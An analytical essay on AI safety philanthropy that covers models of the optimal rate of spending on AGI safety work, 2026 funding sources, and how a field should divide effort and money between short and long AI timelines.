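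Avoiding early dates altogether has its own risks. In his post, Yudkowsky criticises the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, for AI timelines that he believes were bad and says controlled its grants. A movement that had publicly planned for 2050 would look foolish if superintelligence arrived in 2028, and would have prepared for the wrong decade. In the discussion of his own essay, Ord suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This message is short enough for a conversation, and reaching the end of 2027 without such AI would not prove it wrong.

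The reply about probabilities has become harder to use since November. Lifland and colleagues now call a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, so if the year passes without one, their expectation will have been wrong. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but many of the people publicising it want a slowdown. If they get one, 2027 will pass without a Superhuman AI Researcher because people heeded the warning, and the movement will have to persuade the public that the danger was real.

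## How fast a funder should spend

A funder with an endowment has to decide each year how much to spend and how much to keep invested. Invested money grows, but a student programme that starts three years late stays smaller for decades. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a model to find the best spending schedule.

### Two stocks and one deadline

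Their funder holds money, *M*, which earns interest at rate *r* and falls by whatever the funder spends each year on research, *a*, and on influence, *b*:

d*M*/d*t* = *r* × *M* − *a* − *b*

Research covers technical knowledge and skilled researchers. Influence is the degree of control the AI safety community has over how AGI is developed, and can include policy work, contacts at AI companies and community building. Spending adds to each stock, *R* and *I*, while age wears both away. With Cook's default values, and spending in millions of dollars a year, the equations are

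- research: d*R*/d*t* = *a*^0.3 − 0.03 × *R*
- influence: d*I*/d*t* = *b*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 × *c* − 0.25 × *I*

The small exponents on *a* and *b* mean steeply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much research, or 1.15 times as much influence. The term *I*^0.3 makes influence easier to gain for a community that already has some, because people trust it. Competition makes influence harder to gain. The factor *c* measures how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015, and Cook guessed that it had fallen to 0.6 by 2022 and would eventually fall to 0.02.

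The two stocks combine into preparedness, *S*:

*S* = (*γ* × *R*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*) × *I*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *γ* is the importance of research relative to influence, and *ρ* is how easily one can replace the other. When *ρ* is 1 they are perfect substitutes, and when it is very low the scarcer stock limits everything. The S-shaped success curve, written as a logistic function, then turns preparedness into *Q*, the chance of success if AGI arrives at that moment:

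*Q* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*l* × (*S* − *S*₀)))

*S*₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. Since the funder does not know the arrival date, the model averages *Q* over the funder's timelines, *p*(*t*), with a 2% annual discount for other catastrophes that could make the work useless:

∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*

A computer searches for the yearly values of *a* and *b* that make this as large as possible.

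### Five to thirty-five per cent

The table gives the best average annual spending for 2022–2030, as a share of capital. Ranges appear where Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different parts of their text.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
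| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimate that the community actually spends 1–3% a year, which is below every figure in the table. The optimal schedules split the money about equally between research and influence.

A harder problem raises the best spending rate when AGI is near and lowers it when AGI is far away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this, because a funder facing a hard problem starts on its flat lower part. If AGI is due soon, the funder can reach the steep part in time only by spending very heavily. If AGI is decades away, the funder can let the money grow before spending it.

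How much a funder gains from spending at the best rate depends heavily on the difficulty of the safety problem and on AI timelines. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule does 39% better if the problem is of medium difficulty and the median timeline is 2030, but only 1.6% better if the problem is hard and the median is 2050. With medium difficulty and a 2040 median, the gain is 15%, or roughly four percentage points on the chance of success. A 50% larger budget would bring a larger gain, about 22%.

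*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses another model and recommends spending 5% a year for the first decade if AGI is expected within ten years, then 1–2% a year if it hasn't arrived by then. In both models, the best spending rate is higher when timelines are shorter, but for roughly similar timelines the two models' rates differ by a factor of five or more. A funder can therefore be much more confident that shorter timelines call for faster spending than about any particular rate.

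Cook and Corlouer's shortest timeline was also not very short by today's standards. Its median was 2030, which was eight years away in 2022, as 2034 is now. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast could reasonably spend more than 35% a year. A funder who spends 35% of their remaining capital each year still has 42% of the original amount after two years, before any returns, and on that forecast there is at least an even chance that this money will be spent too late.

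### Influence that fades

At Cook's decay rate of 25% a year, influence halves in about 2.8 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.25). It decays because the companies where the community has friends may fall behind, and because new companies and people keep entering the field.

This is a heavy penalty for building a movement too early. If a funder pays for political contacts in 2027 and AGI arrives in 2037, only 8% of the influence is left. Waiting until 2037 to buy it would be better unless the price had risen more than twelvefold, or even more after counting ten years of interest. The price can rise that much in the model, where the fall in *c* from 0.6 to 0.02 makes influence 30 times as expensive.

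Some of what movement builders produce decays more slowly. Cook and Corlouer count skilled researchers as part of the research stock, which loses 3% a year, a half-life of 23 years. On these assumptions, 74% of what a training programme achieved in 2027 would remain in 2037. In the opening example, the briefings build influence and should come shortly before officials need them, while the student programme can come much earlier. A student group that mainly produces enthusiasm should be timed more like the briefings.

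Cook and Corlouer's second model is more favourable to early movement building. It divides the community's resources into capacity that grows, such as people, skills and trust, and direct work that soon goes out of date. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. At first, the community should use no more than about 3% of its capacity each year on direct work if the median forecast for AGI is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. This use should peak after the most likely arrival date, because capacity is still growing faster than the chance of AGI is falling. One reader found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. The result depends heavily on capacity continuing to grow.

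### Betting on one timeline

In the model, a funder should sometimes save for a late AGI arrival even when it expects AGI soon, to prepare for the scenarios where it has a better chance of success. Cook and Corlouer's example has a median AGI arrival date of 2030, a hard problem, a discount rate of only 0.5%, and research that can largely replace influence. Success is unlikely at first, but a few decades of preparation would make it much more likely. Saving works only if influence matters little or does not become too expensive in the meantime.

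The opposite bet is to spend heavily now even though AGI is probably decades away. A funder should make this bet if the median forecast for AGI is 2050, the problem is of medium difficulty, research is a poor replacement for influence, and influence either decays quickly or is rapidly becoming more expensive. Cook and Corlouer thought people should investigate this bet more because the opportunity to make it will not last.

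Anyone choosing between the two bets therefore needs to estimate how much influence will cost in the future. That cost appears to be rising. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards. A small policy grant has to compete with sums like that for officials' attention, even when both donors want similar rules.

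If there will be a warning shortly before AGI arrives, the best schedule in the model also involves spending more beforehand. With this "fire alarm", the funder learns exactly when AGI will come and has time to spend some of the remaining money. Being able to spend 10% of it in six months increases the value of the schedule by 36%, and being able to spend 20% in a year increases it by 56%. Cook and Corlouer suspect that a warning works like a larger endowment, because the last-minute spending makes it possible to reach the steep part of the curve and so makes earlier spending more effective.

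Philip Trammell, an economist who studies when philanthropists should give, found an error in this part of the model, which makes the value of money spent after the alarm depend on the unit of currency. Cook used an exponent of 0.2 for influence before the alarm and 0.1 after it, to represent worse returns after the alarm. For $500 million of spending, counting in millions gives 500^0.2 = 3.5 before and 500^0.1 = 1.9 after, so returns worsen as intended. Counting in billions gives 0.87 before and 0.93 after, so returns improve. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm and that measuring in millions avoids the reversal. The objection doesn't change the recommended rates, but it makes the 36% and 56% figures less trustworthy.

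### Quick guesses and a missing fortune

Trammell thought the model was largely on the right track but that its mistakes were large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable. Its inputs are another reason for caution, because there are about 40 and Cook reports spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". When Cook varied nearly all the inputs at once, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, near the bottom of the headline range.

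The model also fixes the arrival date, so it leaves out any delay that a campaign for a pause wins. And it includes almost no research by anyone outside the funder's control, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, especially on long timelines. If outsiders will do most of the work, the funder's schedule hardly matters. One reader also objected that the model leaves out the reputation for extravagance that a movement may get by spending far more than before.

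In work published on 24 October 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that the effective altruism community had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks later, making the estimate out of date. Cook and Corlouer had assumed that about $4 billion of the total was for AI safety. In their sensitivity test, halving that sum lowers the value of the best spending schedule by 31%. A poorer funder should also spend a smaller share each year, since it may have to save before it can reach the steep part of the curve.

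Trammell's main objection is to the assumption of a single funder. A funder who controls only part of the AI safety budget has to anticipate what the others will do and how they will react, which turns an optimisation problem into a game. Games become unmanageable much sooner as the modeller adds detail. Suppose two donors both want a student programme to exist. Each may wait in the hope that the other will pay, so the programme starts late even though either would have funded it at once if alone. Trammell's own game model leads to different conclusions about timing.

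Cook answered that the community shares the goal of avoiding an AI catastrophe, so treating it as one actor was close enough. Trammell accepted that this might be true. Treating the community as one actor is harder to justify in 2026, because the largest new source of money is the staff of one company, who will decide separately. *AI safety funder bulletin* also lists both a long-established fund that makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 and a training organisation that started making grants only this year.

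### Money in 2026

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Outsiders can't calculate what percentage of capital this represents, because the amount set aside for AI safety is not public. Spending $1 billion a year would fall within the model's range of 5–35% for any endowment between $2.9 billion and $20 billion. The complaint that the community spends only 1–3% may no longer be true.

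Much more money may be coming. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November, and Canelakes describes three sources of charitable money from the company and its staff:

| Source | Approximate value | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable for grants |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching shares | $76 billion at $95 a share | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
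| The seven founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding; sales restricted for up to a year |

Only part of this will go to AI safety. If AI safety received a tenth of the employees' money (an invented share), it would have $7.6 billion, and spending 5–35% of that a year, the model's range, would come to between $380 million and $2.7 billion annually. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, said in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that wealth from the AI companies could produce about $40 billion a year for all causes if donors spent 10% of their assets annually. He added that he had basically no idea how much of it Coefficient Giving would handle.

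Donations from Anthropic employees may come late for anyone with short timelines. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. If they then fund a new organisation that needs a year to hire its staff, its work will begin in 2028. The value of the pledges is also uncertain, as Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 two sessions later. One forum contributor recalls people who left their jobs in 2022 to start AI safety organisations, counting on FTX money that disappeared within months. Organisers who expand now because they expect Anthropic money are taking a similar risk, though a smaller one if they wait for signed grants before hiring.

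### Before the wave or after it

If a lot more money is coming, donors who can give today have an advantage. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) made this case almost a year before the share sale. Its author wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Coefficient Giving began funding it, and did not want to repeat the mistake. Coefficient Giving is scaling up for a similar reason. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them today than in two years, and a larger field will be able to use the later money better. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that new groups need years to earn the trust of policymakers and AI companies, and a late donation cannot make up for that time.

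MacAskill disagrees. According to Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), he argued in a draft that large donors should invest now and give most of their money away during the intelligence explosion, partly because AI shares may rise so much and partly because AI systems will be doing people's work by then. He suggested giving perhaps 5% before the end of 2029, while Carol N would give 30–50%. Spread evenly from August 2026, that is about 1.5% a year for MacAskill and 9–15% for Carol N. Only Carol N's figure is within Cook and Corlouer's range.

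Carol N's main argument is about a donor's share of all relevant philanthropy. A billion dollars might be half of this year's total. If the donor waits until it has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other holders of AI stock plan to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's share will be 1%. By this measure, giving now is 50 times as good.

That measure assumes returns diminish about as steeply as in Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model. If the good done instead rises with the square root of the total, giving now is only about 2.6 times as good as waiting, and if returns are constant, waiting is ten times as good as giving now. Carol N's second objection does not depend on how steeply returns diminish. Once AI systems can fully replace human staff, people may already have lost the influence the money was supposed to buy. A donor who agrees with Christiano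 about how little control humans would then have should not save much for that time.

A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* gave a simple rule for donors who hold AI shares, using made-up numbers. Suppose a donor values $1 for a favourite project now as much as $1.70 for the same project in a year. Money the donor could give to any project is more useful, so $1.40 of it in a year would be just as good as the $1 now. The donor should then wait only if the shares are likely to return more than 40% over the year. A donor with shorter timelines would need a higher return.

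Neither side can spend money without people to choose the grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and very few advisers who can find and vet projects for them. Coefficient Giving also says staff time is the main limit on its growth. It has responded by approving grants faster, in one case 12 days after the first conversation. Recruiting an experienced grantmaker is a form of movement building that produces results quickly, and it lets other people's money be put to good use faster.

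### Buying research at short notice

The case for saving is stronger if funders can buy research done by AI when they need it, which is one reason Forethought advises them to aim closer to 2035. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the fullest recent data on this. When staff gave OpenAI's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

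The agents' success depended heavily on the task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when working on complex code for running models. If all tasks took equally long and checking the results took no time, a person helped by agents with a 46% success rate would have to do only the other 54% of tasks, and could finish 1.85 times as many tasks overall. The multiple would be 4.8 with a 79% success rate and 1.3 with a 25% rate. Real gains are smaller because someone has to check which results are wrong.

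Money can already buy a great deal of research labour within a day, whereas adding a new researcher takes months or years. But for now, most of that labour needs people to direct it. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that the company's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. A funder who saved everything for a sudden purchase of AI labour would have few people able to direct it. The ratio also comes from OpenAI's own tasks and may not hold for alignment research, much of which is harder to check than a training run.

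With logarithmic returns, a trained recruit is worth about as much as before, not 1.85 times as much. Agents speed up the recruit, but they also speed up everyone else in the field, and the two effects cancel.

The balance changes when AI systems can do the research without supervision. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* considers the view that most of the relevant work will happen at the last moment, which would make today's work matter little. Whether that is right depends on how human and AI labour combine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 people and AI systems equal to 1,000 people are working on a problem, and a funder trains one more person. If human and AI labour add up, the total rises by 0.1%. If people's ideas multiply what the AI systems achieve, for example by directing them to better questions, the total could rise by 10%.

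Training therefore keeps its value longest for work that depends on choosing questions, judging results or having other people's trust. A course that teaches students to write experiment code in three years' time prepares them for tasks that agents are rapidly learning to do. Greenblatt's spring forecast gives an even chance that AI research will be fully automated before many of today's first-year students could finish a doctorate. Research mentors, grantmakers and policy staff are less exposed to automation, and a funder that wanted to spend a large reserve quickly would need them.

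## Dividing the field's effort across scenarios

Once a funder has decided how much to spend this year, it still has to divide the money between short and long timelines, and the AI safety field has to divide its people in the same way. It would be a mistake for everyone to work on the same scenario, because returns diminish. The thousandth person preparing for advanced AI in 2028 adds much less than the first did. One contributor can still spend a whole career on a single scenario, because someone who joins 1,000 others increases their combined effort by only 0.1%, which barely changes the value of the next hour of work.

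### The proportional rule

The best division has a simple form if returns in every scenario are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's models. Suppose that scenario *s* has probability *p*(*s*) and receives *x*(*s*) units of work. Its weight, *w*(*s*), is how much good the same percentage increase in work would do there compared with elsewhere, if the scenario occurred. The field then wants to make

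Σ *p*(*s*) × *w*(*s*) × ln *x*(*s*)

as large as possible with a fixed total amount of work. One more unit of work on a scenario adds

*p*(*s*) × *w*(*s*) ÷ *x*(*s*)

If this were larger for early arrival than for late arrival, moving a unit of work from late to early would help. At the best division it is therefore equal everywhere, so each scenario's share of the work is proportional to its probability times its weight:

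share(*s*) = *p*(*s*) × *w*(*s*) ÷ Σ *p* × *w*

The weight can include how dangerous a scenario is, how precisely people can target their work and how good the future would be without a takeover. It must leave out neglectedness, because dividing by *x* already accounts for that. Levin's adjusted weights include neglectedness, so they would need correcting before use in this formula.

Suppose early arrival has a one-in-three chance and three times the weight of late arrival. Multiplying chance by weight gives 1 for early arrival and 0.67 for late arrival, so the ideal split is 60 to 40. Now suppose the field already has 100 units of work, and 80 of them serve short timelines. The 60 to 40 split applies to the total rather than to new work alone, so after ten more units the targets are 66 for short timelines and 44 for long ones. Short timelines already have more than 66, so all ten new units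 should go to long ones. An extra unit is worth 0.6 ÷ 80 = 0.0075 on short timelines and 0.4 ÷ 20 = 0.02 on long ones, about 2.7 times as much. Long timelines should receive all new work until they have 53 units.

However, the total for late arrival should also include the work that others will do if AI takes longer to arrive. If they add more than 33 units to the 20 that already serve long timelines, the total will pass 53 without the next ten units, which should then go to short timelines. A division of effort that looks lopsided today may therefore be about right, but judging this requires a guess about work that nobody has started. This argument applies less fully to movement building, because some of that later work will happen only if someone recruits for it now.

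### When the rule fails

The rule assumes that each unit of work serves one scenario, but some work serves several, such as training policy staff who could advise the government in 2028 or 2038. In a field with the ideal 60 to 40 split, an extra unit is worth 0.01 in either scenario, so a flexible project is better if it does more than half as much good in each scenario as a specialised project would do in one. In the lopsided field, it has to do at least 73% as much, because the alternative is specialised long-timeline work, which is very neglected.

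Projects with a minimum size can also make it hard to split money in the right proportion. Suppose a funder with $10 million should put $4 million into long timelines, but the smallest useful research institute costs $6 million. The funder has to spend too much on long timelines or find a smaller project. This matters less for the whole field, because one funder can pay for the institute while others cover short timelines, provided they tell each other what they are doing.

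Returns may also not be logarithmic. The table shows how the ideal split changes with the shape of the returns when the ratio of probability times weight between the scenarios stays at 60 to 40.

| How the benefit changes with work | Best split, short to long |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to work | 100 to 0 |
| Rises with the square root of work | 69 to 31 |
| Rises with the logarithm of work | 60 to 40 |
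| Shortfall from full success halves when work doubles | 55 to 45 |

The more slowly returns diminish, the more the field should concentrate on the better scenario. If returns increase at first, as they do on the lower part of the success curve, a field with few resources may do best to put everything into one scenario until it reaches the steep part of the curve.

### Hedging and betting

In his Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord distinguishes hedging against early AI from betting on it. Hedging means giving short timelines somewhat more effort than their probability alone warrants, because the world will be least prepared if AI comes soon. Betting goes further and makes the field's success depend on AI arriving early.

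The proportional rule offers a rough test. A field that shared Ord's 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, and gave that scenario three times the weight of later ones, would devote 43% of its effort to it, which is a strong hedge. To justify devoting 80%, it would have to give the early scenario 16 times the weight of later ones. A field that put the chance of early arrival at 50% would need to give it only four times the weight. An outsider therefore needs to know which forecast a field uses to tell whether it is hedging or betting.

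Ord strongly recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more to hedge against early AI. He thinks that people already working to make the AI transition go well are hedging strongly, and may have started to bet on early AI. These views are compatible because a government that has barely considered early AI can improve by giving it more weight, while a community that discusses little else can improve by giving it less.

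Ord thinks anyone who takes long timelines seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever now controls the companies and governments, and more open to ideas that could not work in today's world. A movement betting on 2028 has good reason to court today's leaders, while one that is only hedging against it would keep some of its people independent of them.

### One forecast, different jobs

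Delaney argues that people should specialise in different timelines even when they agree on which is most likely. Staff at leading AI companies and officials in key posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and school pupils on longer ones. A pupil has no influence before 2029 comparable to that of an engineer who can change how a company trains its next model. Even a pupil who thinks AI will probably arrive by then should therefore mostly prepare for the possibility that it won't.

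Personal advantages can outweigh an imbalance in the field. In the lopsided example, a unit of long-timeline work is worth 2.7 times as much as a unit of short-timeline work. An engineer who is five times as productive on short-timeline work should still stay there. Someone who is equally good at both should switch to long-timeline work, so correcting an imbalance falls mainly to newcomers and generalists. Once the field is balanced, even a small personal advantage is enough to determine which work someone should do.

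Specialisation can also happen within one organisation. Last year Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving to work out what the funder should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The funder's other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across timelines. The funder's leadership thinks most of its work is worth doing even if timelines are long.

### How many people and how much money

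*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed public count, estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Technical staff rose from 300 to 600, and staff in policy, governance and advocacy from 100 to 500. The total grew by about 40% a year. A curve fitted to the number of technical staff since 2010 gives annual growth of 21%.

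The counts rely on organisations' websites and some guesswork. One reader from a university centre listed with 25 staff thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Another expected omissions to outweigh such overcounting, because many academics do safety research without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation. Comparing the count with BlueDot Impact's October 2026 estimate of two to three thousand suggests that the field may have doubled in a year, but the two estimates probably also differ in whom they include.

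The 2025 count does not classify work by timeline, but its lists of organisations contain a few clues. The figures below sum the lists' entries for active groups.

| Kind of work | Full-time equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy organisations | 79 | 7% |
| Groups whose names or universities place them in China | 25 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | Under 1% |

Agent foundations and work in China are among the most likely candidates for specialised long-timeline work, and both are tiny. Agent foundations is mathematical research on how any goal-directed system would reason, so it does not depend on AI resembling today's models. The estimate for China is probably too low, since a reader suggested Chinese research institutes as a place to look for missing groups. Advocacy, which can matter on very short timelines, is also small. About nine-tenths of the field does something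 else, mostly research on current AI systems or policy.

Funding has grown faster than staff. The estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $1.8 billion for 2026, compared with roughly $550 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, should direct about $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, about $250 million. The figures are often best guesses and count some grants twice. Because Coefficient Giving provides more than half the money, how it splits its funding between short and long timelines strongly affects the split across the whole field.

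Coefficient Giving's published total has no separate figure for field building, but individual grants give some idea of scale. Kairos received $50 million for two years, one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety field building. That averages $25 million a year, about 2.5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. By comparison, Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

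### How plans changed as forecasts shortened

Early in 2025, *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* advised student organisers to focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two to three years. It recommended governance for technically able students who would need longer, since that field has less existing work to learn. One reader replied that undergraduates would often be more promising over two years, because people with little experience in AI safety had produced some of its best work.

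The same guide advised groups to keep records and train successors in case timelines were longer than expected, because finding a successor is much easier than reviving a group that has shut down. This is a good example of a hedge that takes little effort. The guide quoted a forecast by Kokotajlo that gave a 38% chance, apparently of AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs, by the end of 2026. AI now looks very unlikely to reach that level by then. Two more intakes of students have since arrived at universities, and a group that had trained successors was still there to recruit them.

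80,000 Hours changed its whole strategy in 2025 to focus on AGI. It thought that AGI could plausibly arrive within several years and that people had limited time to influence it before governments and companies settled on laws and norms. Open Philanthropy handed the funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos that year, but mainly because it wanted to pass small-grant programmes in general to other organisations, rather than because of timelines.

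Although new organisations take time to build, Coefficient Giving put more effort into starting them as its timelines shortened. According to its May 2026 call for applicants, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, this meant identifying gaps, finding founders and helping them start quickly. The funder had not received good unsolicited applications to fill those gaps. Creating organisations took so much staff time that it closed an open call for proposals. If that call would have attracted ideas nobody at the funder had considered, some of them may now go unfunded.

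Training programmes are trying to supply founders. MATS (2026) has moved to three fellowships a year and added a track for people who want to start organisations or build the field. According to MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, high-impact organisations increasingly lack managers and are receiving money faster than they can use it. Fellows on this track spend 12 weeks building a project and may be able to extend for another 6 to 12 months. An organisation that starts this way in 2027 could be useful before 2029, though with little time to spare.

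Kairos made the most surprising change. When it began in 2024, it estimated that its most promising participants would take one to three years to have an impact, and it considered moving away from early-career people because that might be too slow. It now estimates five to nine months and is expanding its support for student groups. Applications to SPAR, its research training programme, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, although more of them were weak.

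This revision strengthens the case for recruiting students on short timelines, but it covers only roughly the top 10% of people in SPAR and the top 30% in Kairos's programme for student organisers. Kairos attributes the shorter delay mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led people to leave university or well-paid jobs. The delay has therefore shortened partly because forecasts have, and it could lengthen again if people came to expect AI later. Some of those who left university might have contributed more in the 2030s if they had finished their training.

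Kairos grew from three people in January to 12, and plans to have 18 by the end of the year. One reader worried that it was spreading itself thin by trying so many new directions. Diminishing returns are a reason for the field to diversify, but not every organisation in it has to.

### Disagreement over the present division

Ord suspects that the field underrates work that takes five or more years to produce results. His own experience supports taking such work seriously. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. This shows that slow movement building can achieve a lot, but one unusually successful project doesn't show how much it usually achieves.

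Levin's weights in Multiplier put 44% on the period before 2029, and Levin is not sure that the field divides its effort very differently. A report by Michael Dickens, published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, makes nearly the opposite complaint to Ord's. According to its summary, much current AI safety work is most useful if timelines are longer than 15 years, even though forecasts give a 25–75% chance of transformative AI within 5 to 10 years. Dickens thinks the field puts too little into work that would help on short timelines, especially efforts to get policies adopted.

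Ord and Dickens may be classifying the same work differently. For example, a researcher could find a better way to detect deception in today's models within months, and the result could concern systems much like those of 2028. This looks like short-term work by Ord's measure, which is how soon work brings benefits. But Rethink Priorities stresses in its summary that research reduces risk only when companies or governments adopt it, and Dickens says policy research would ideally have 10 to 20 years to produce a consensus before anyone campaigned for the results. If the time needed for consensus and adoption is counted, much of the same research suits long timelines. Since research makes up most of the field, the choice of measure could decide whether short or long timelines look neglected.

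The evidence for a shortage of advocacy is better than the evidence for either claim about timelines. Dickens cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that three times as many people research AI governance as advocate for it. Rethink Priorities' quick estimates put funding for getting safety policies implemented at less than 10% of research funding. If the two kinds of work mattered equally and had logarithmic returns, one more advocate would do three times as much good as one more governance researcher. Dickens similarly assumes, when comparing causes, that cost-effectiveness may be inversely proportional to the amount already invested.

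Campaigns to slow AI down have received particularly little funding. PauseAI reports having had $600,000 since it started in 2023, less than 0.1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. PauseAI describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with it but could not act without public support. The group was arguing for its own work, so the story is weak evidence that more money would produce that support. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action may be easing the wider funding shortage, though that group advocates safeguards rather than a pause.

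Nobody appears to have measured how the field divides its effort between timelines. Ord says it is hard to know the full portfolio, and Delaney suggests the analysis as a project for someone else. A large funder could start by asking every grantee what share of a project's value would remain if transformative AI arrived by the end of 2028, by 2035, or later. The answers would be guesses, and grantees would have an incentive to claim that their work suits every timeline. Even so, the answers would show whether most of the field's work depends on having 15 years.

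### One budget under two forecasts

Suppose a donor has $10 million for movement building, and no project can run on less than $1 million. If each activity has its own logarithmic returns, the proportional rule applies to activities as well as scenarios. Each activity's share of the budget is then proportional to its average usefulness across scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. The usefulness scores in the table, from 0 to 10, are invented and reflect how long each activity takes to produce results.

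Ord's figures imply roughly a 10% chance of transformative AI before 2029, 30% in 2029–2035 and 60% later. Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 35–65% for AI better than top experts before 2028, and someone near the middle of that range might put 60% on transformative AI before 2029. The November column uses that 60%, with invented figures of 25% for 2029–2035 and 15% for later.

| Activity | Usefulness before 2029 | 2029–2035 | After 2035 | Ord's forecast | November forecast |
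|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting experienced people | 6 | 6 | 4 | $1.56m | $3.08m |
| Fellowships | 3 | 7 | 6 | $1.95m | $2.41m |
| University groups | 1 | 6 | 8 | $2.18m | $1.78m |
| Public campaign | 6 | 4 | 3 | $1.17m | $2.73m |
| Field building in China | 0 | 3 | 8 | $1.86m | None |
| School outreach | 0 | 1 | 6 | $1.27m | None |

On Ord's forecast, experienced recruitment scores 0.1 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. The six scores add up to 30.7, so this activity receives 16% of the money. On the November forecast, the work in China would receive $900,000 and school outreach $530,000. Both amounts are below the minimum, so the donor drops these two activities and divides their money among the others.

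Recruiting experienced people, fellowships, university groups and the public campaign all receive money in both budgets. Adding up the smaller of the two amounts for each gives about $6.5 million that the donor would spend the same way under either forecast, even though one forecast puts six times as much probability on arrival before 2029 as the other. A donor who gave the two forecasts equal odds would drop only school outreach, which would otherwise receive $970,000.

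Diminishing returns produce much of this overlap. If returns were constant, the donor would put everything into university groups under Ord's forecast and everything into recruiting experienced people under the November forecast.

The donor's best split can also depend on what other funders spend. If they were already spending $5 million on the same university groups, those groups would have more than their share of the combined $15 million under either forecast. The donor should then spend the whole $10 million elsewhere.
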